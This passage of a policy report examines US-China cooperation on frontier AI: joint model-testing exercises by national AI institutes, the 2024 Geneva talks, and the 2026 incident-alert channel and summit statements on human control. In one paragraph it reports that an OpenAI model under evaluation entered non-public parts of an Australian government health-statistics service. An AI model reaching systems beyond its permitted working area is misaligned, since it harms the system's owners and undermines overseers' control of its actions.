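American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, which was a pilot. For the second, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI system both graded the answers. The safeguards and the automated grading both worked better in some languages than in others.

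This finding matters for any agreement that includes tests. If American experts tested a model in English and Chinese experts tested it in Mandarin, they might get different results even if both were honest. Their results might also differ because one side's automated grader was less reliable. The institutes can now warn negotiators about both problems and have some practice telling them apart.

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about how the models ranked. One difficulty is that the result depends on how many tries an agent gets. If an agent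 had a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 89% chance in ten. An agreement between two governments on what level of skill is dangerous would therefore mean little unless they also agreed on the number of tries.

The United States was less prominent after the first exercise. UK AISI's list of nine participants in the third exercise does not include the United States, although Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participants. In December 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the network's members in San Diego. The network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according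 to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The new name suited a US administration that disliked talk of AI safety, and it may have helped keep the Americans involved. Members agreed on a first set of principles for evaluating AI after the San Diego meeting and have since published a best-practice document. NIST (2026), the American center's parent agency, said the early consensus reflected much of the center's own work, including a draft guide to automated tests. It also promised that the center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Like the engineers in ISO, the members have kept working together by concentrating on measurement, and they have not had to decide what should happen when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

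Several Chinese organisations presented China's counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, but China has remained outside the network. It prefers other venues. Its 2025 plan for governing AI supports standards work in the ITU, ISO and IEC, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), and in 2026 it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Americans and Chinese thus work together on general AI standards in SC 42, but the Americans have practised testing advanced models mostly with friendly governments.

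### What later negotiators could use

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons requires the laboratories that analyse its samples to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, and to pass regular trials in which many laboratories analyse the same samples. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all qualified. Most users of the standard have nothing to do with weapons, but it gave the organisation a tested way to judge whether a laboratory was competent. The organisation could have written its own rules, so the standard mainly saved it time and gave it auditors who already knew how to apply the standard.

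The institutes' joint tests could become the AI equivalent of those laboratory trials. Each side would test the same model, compare results and look for the cause of any difference before a real dispute arose. The seismologists did something similar with earthquakes, but their trials included Soviet scientists. Chinese institutes still have to learn the network's methods or persuade its members to accept theirs.

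A treaty already uses terms from another technical forum, the OECD. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, whose experts had revised their definition the year before, and its drafters avoided a long argument over what they were regulating. The United States and the EU both signed the convention, but China did not take part, and it doesn't limit how capable a model may be. No binding agreement between governments yet appears to depend on the network's joint tests.

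None of these bodies can stop a company from training or releasing a model. World trade rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, but they allow exceptions, including for national security. The United States and China would almost certainly claim that exception for limits on frontier AI. An ISO standard could therefore supply the method of measurement without obliging either country to accept a limit.

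SC 42 could bring the two countries' testers together sooner than expanding the network would, because both countries are already members and Chinese experts lead some of its work. A technical specification on how to repeat a test of an AI agent would reveal few secrets. But the experts would need months to draft and approve it, and would have to update it as models changed. Washington and Beijing could compare tests of their strongest models more quickly through a small direct exchange, which could use the institutes' methods without waiting for every SC 42 member to comment.

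## What the US-China talks on frontier AI drew on

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, in Geneva. They held no more formal talks on those risks until September 2026, when the two governments also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. No other rivals have begun to cooperate on frontier AI, so these talks are the most direct test of whether earlier work on lower-stakes issues helps with higher-stakes ones.

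| Meeting | Who led for the United States | Who led for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department officials | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump | Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
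| New York, September 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | He Lifeng, Vice Premier | First dialogue, American proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump | Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

Xi is the only person in the table who took part in both years. Lower-ranking Chinese officials may have provided more continuity, but a new administration in Washington had replaced the people who ran the first round.

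### Geneva in May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both governments called the meeting constructive, but they started no joint project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington seems to have wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

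MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. They name Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department as the leaders of the American team. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the people on both sides as generalists. These accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, so they probably knew the subject better than diplomats responsible for North America did, but policy officials don't test models. China also sent officials from its science ministry and its internet regulator, though only to support the diplomats.

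The Geneva meeting concentrated on military uses of AI, yet neither government put arms control specialists in charge. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry did not lead the Chinese delegation. Diplomats had by then spent ten years discussing autonomous weapons, and the meeting was an obvious occasion to use what they had learned. They led neither delegation, which counts against the idea that veterans of one AI negotiation go on to lead the next.

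### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement. The timing is consistent with this, and officials who had already met may have found it easier to agree on the wording. But the United States, Britain and France had publicly made the same promise in 2022, so the idea predates the Geneva meeting.

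China had declined a similar pledge in Seoul two months before Lima. The Seoul text covered many other military uses of AI, so Beijing may not have objected to the nuclear pledge itself. If each government already intended to keep humans in control for its own reasons, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe, the dialogue could do little more than let them say so jointly.

The dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Asia Society thinks this happened mainly because diplomats and White House staff had run it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. That probably gives staffing too much weight, since a president who wanted the talks could have sent new people, and Geopolitechs describes Trump's government as lukewarm about them and more interested in chip exports. Still, the naval reviews under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement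 continued through every change of president. An AI dialogue run by permanent agencies with their own reasons to continue might have had a better chance.

### Why the talks resumed

Bessent linked the new talks to the abilities of new models. In a CNBC interview during the May 2026 Beijing summit, he described "a step function jump with Anthropic Mythos", the model that had found previously unknown software flaws, and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He then said the United States and China would discuss guardrails and write a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors (such as criminals and terrorists).

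China had reason to worry about who already had Mythos. Anthropic was sharing the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems, and by July it had reached 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and in June the US government restricted foreign access to the model by law. Around the time of the summit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of fast-growing risks and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world in managing them.

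Some Chinese experts had asked for talks before Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Trump had been planning his trip to Beijing since 2025. Mythos probably explains why Washington took up the idea of an AI dialogue that spring, but the idea and the summit plans came first.

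Even then, Trump was hesitant. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi was still using in November. Two days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The White House had not formally announced it.

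### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about eighteen. On 20 September he and He Lifeng finished a weekend of talks in New York, ahead of Xi's state visit, and Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026).

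The meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the AI dialogue and its follow-up work both fall under the trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and He had been bargaining over tariffs for more than a year, and Trump had authorized Bessent to do so.

The two governments used a channel set up for tariff talks to settle matters of frontier AI. This supports the idea that hard bargaining gives people practice and contacts they can use later. It gives much less support to the advice to begin with lower-stakes AI issues. Tariffs are not an AI issue, neither government considered them minor, and neither the channel nor the lead negotiators came from the discussions of autonomous weapons, technical standards and military AI.

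Five days after Bessent described his proposal, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had accepted it. Officials may have quietly prepared the agreement beforehand, but the speed still suggests that two willing governments don't need years of groundwork to agree on a channel. The Americans and Soviets took about ten weeks to negotiate their hotline in 1963, but their agreement specified the equipment and the cable route.

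The AI texts are much shorter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as announcing a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still said "AI". The difference may be harmless, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but it is an awkward start for two governments that have to define an AI incident.

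Running the dialogue through the trade talks also has drawbacks. The tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could lose its forum. The Asia Society adds that the Treasury is not normally a major player on AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a part in the talks.

The negotiators kept the dispute over chip controls out of the AI talks. China had complained about the controls at the AI meeting in 2024. In New York, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the AI agenda, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Roytburg reported that looser controls were still one of the main things Xi wanted from his visit to Washington that week.

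### An incident channel without thresholds

The US and Chinese governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what either government should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of this in private. If they haven't, officials will have to decide during an emergency whether they are supposed to call.

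In June 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A channel for all serious incidents might cover this case because the model had left the area where it was supposed to work, but a channel for threats to Chinese or American security might not, because the service was Australian and the known damage was small.

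An American official would also have to learn of such an incident before telling Beijing. The developers are private companies, and a company might spend weeks working out what its model had done or whether it had to tell anyone. The channel can warn Beijing quickly only if American companies report quickly to Washington. That depends on domestic rules, which an agreement between two presidents does not create.

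Christopher LaRoche thinks that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The September summit also produced a promise of faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. If an American AI agent accidentally disabled a Chinese power station, it would be unclear whether Washington should use the AI channel, the military one or both, and messages from two departments might confuse Beijing more than a single message would.

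The governments could have copied many earlier arrangements, including the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the published AI texts contain no comparable rules or complaints procedure. They also contain nothing to prevent calls from going unanswered, as happened on earlier US-China hotlines.

Trump's comments add to the uncertainty. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should always be under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described the appearance as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Less than two weeks before the New York talks, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race,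 as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026), so he evidently thinks a warning system is compatible with trying to win.

### What unofficial experts contributed

Several experts had proposed something like the new channel. In May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested communication about AI incidents. The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing three years earlier. The public record does not show where Bessent got the idea, and he could equally have taken it from the well-known Cold War hotline.

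The agenda Bessent described on 10 November matches experts' proposals more closely. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xiao had recommended exchanges on safety evaluation, and in July MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended sharing testing methods. Officials may have read these proposals, or they may have reached the same conclusion because testing is a fairly safe subject. China's public summary of the agreement didn't mention testing.

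Unofficial talks have at least kept some of the experts in contact. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua center where Xiao works have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, the center's founding chair, had been a senior diplomat, so she could take ideas from those discussions to people in government. That makes it plausible that the unofficial talks influenced the official ones. Stronger evidence would be a participant joining an official delegation, or a draft from the unofficial talks appearing in an official text, but neither is publicly known to have happened.

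The phrase "human control" can be traced back to governments. China's Global AI Governance Initiative said in October 2023 that AI should always remain under human control, and the Lima statement used the phrase for nuclear weapons a year later. So Xi didn't need to borrow it from Yoshua Bengio and others, though Roytburg points out that his words in Washington closely resembled what they had told the UN Security Council the day before. American officials more often speak of human judgment, as the Pentagon has since 2012.

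The phrase has also varied in scope. In Lima it applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Xi applies it to all AI, which could include a chatbot, a factory robot and a system that designs its own successor. Both governments can repeat a phrase that broad without finding out whether they agree.

### Shenzhen and Geneva in the same week

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. The same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on Thursday. CCW members adopted their text early on Saturday without the word "negotiate", after the Russian and American objections.

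The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On Friday, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported. He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not record an agreement or mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate about AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. In May only Beijing had formally announced the AI dialogue, and in November only Washington described the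 military promise. The September agreement on an incident channel is more certain because both governments published it in similar words.

The two leaders spent an hour on a different task from the one that 128 states had failed to complete in thirteen years. The CCW conference was deciding whether to negotiate binding rules on individual weapons, while Bessent described an unwritten promise about major operations. If a general ordered an attack and released a thousand drones that chose their own targets, the promise would allow it because a human had launched the operation. Many supporters of a treaty would want to prohibit such an attack.

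The CCW's experts had also gone further than Shenzhen in a report two months earlier, in September. The report was not binding either, but the United States and China both accepted its paragraphs on control and human judgment, which applied to the use of the weapons themselves.

People who favour small steps can see a progression from nuclear weapons in 2024 to autonomous weapons in September 2026 and major military operations in November, with each text making the next easier to accept, as a precedent should. However, Bessent's reported remarks mentioned neither earlier text. The American government had also voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems the year before, so it wasn't simply building on the Lima statement.

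The week's events are some evidence against the view that lower-stakes talks do harm. If Bessent described it correctly, the presidents reached an understanding on a closely related subject despite the deadlock in Geneva. People who hold that view can reply that the United States and China succeeded by meeting outside the UN. They can also warn that American officials may now cite Shenzhen as a reason not to negotiate a treaty. None appears to have done so yet, but it would be an obvious argument to make at the next CCW meeting.

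National interest explains most of what happened. The Shenzhen promise didn't require either government to give up anything, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons could require the United States to give up a good deal, and its diplomats weakened the mandate. Washington also tightened chip controls to keep its lead. National interest is less useful for explaining why the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks rather than the 2024 channel. Existing contacts seem to have mattered there.

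The week offers some evidence that rivals can keep AI safety separate from chips. Xi met Trump three days after the new restrictions, and AI risks stayed on the agenda. This is mildly reassuring given Haas's doubts about keeping connected issues apart. But the Shenzhen understanding didn't require China to do anything it might have refused to do in protest. A better test would be if new chip controls arrived just before China was due to let American experts test one of its models.

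The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on Thursday. The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said in 1985. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without saying when it would begin and made no arms control commitments. Governments with growing arsenals find the 1985 sentence easy to repeat. The promised dialogue may be more useful, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks. It could also give Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua a place to pursue his proposal to extend the Lima statement to Russia.

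### How much the dialogue should attempt

In a Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander say they want the AI dialogue to avoid negotiation altogether. Specialists would meet regularly to share what they know about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare ways of testing models and making them safer. Neither government would have to do anything in return for the other's actions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

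Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, would seek some limits on Chinese AI development and accept modest limits on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two countries could use the dialogue to manage crises and set red lines on matters such as AI-assisted cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust.

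Under their plan, the two governments could start quickly and would have nothing to verify. But, as Downs and colleagues would recognise, the exchange would reveal little about whether either side could be trusted to observe a limit, because neither would have made a promise to keep or break. It could still produce testing methods that both sides understand, and a later agreement would need those whether or not trust had grown.

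The Asia Society doubts that even a modest exchange will last without institutions to carry it out. It warns that leaders who endorse a dialogue without giving any agency the means to continue it create "a channel rather than a process". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. The Treasury has the president's confidence but much less technical knowledge. In Beijing, several ministries and agencies handle the subject, and none has clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model. Even if experts from both countries agreed on a good safety test, it isn't clear who in either government could make developers use it.

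American politics has made this harder. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month asked developers to voluntarily let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The benchmark is secret, so any exchange of testing methods with China would have to leave out the US government's most important new test.

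Choosing the first subject is also difficult. The Asia Society suggests that the risk of AI helping someone build biological or nuclear weapons may be easiest to discuss, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. American nuclear laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for this risk since April 2024, so the United States already has people with experience. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, since Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and would not want to reveal its own methods. But the cyber abilities of new models brought the two governments back to talks, and leaders may lose interest in a dialogue that avoids the subject.

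Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This would suit both plans and show whether the two governments can do routine work between summits, which has so far been the weakest part of the arrangement. Bessent says the two countries' leaders have never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the first AI dialogue ended when one of the two presidents who had started it left office.

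Trade negotiators have made more progress than AI negotiators in turning summit promises into regular work. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which would choose goods for lower tariffs. The board first met on 13 November, by video, and officials are preparing a working group on agriculture. The second AI exchange was also due in November, but by 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

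Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they may decide what happens to the tariff truce. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects them to favour easy subjects such as farm trade, which he thinks could build mutual trust. An AI working group with named officials and a fixed timetable would be almost as easy to agree on, and its first task could be to decide which incidents require a call.
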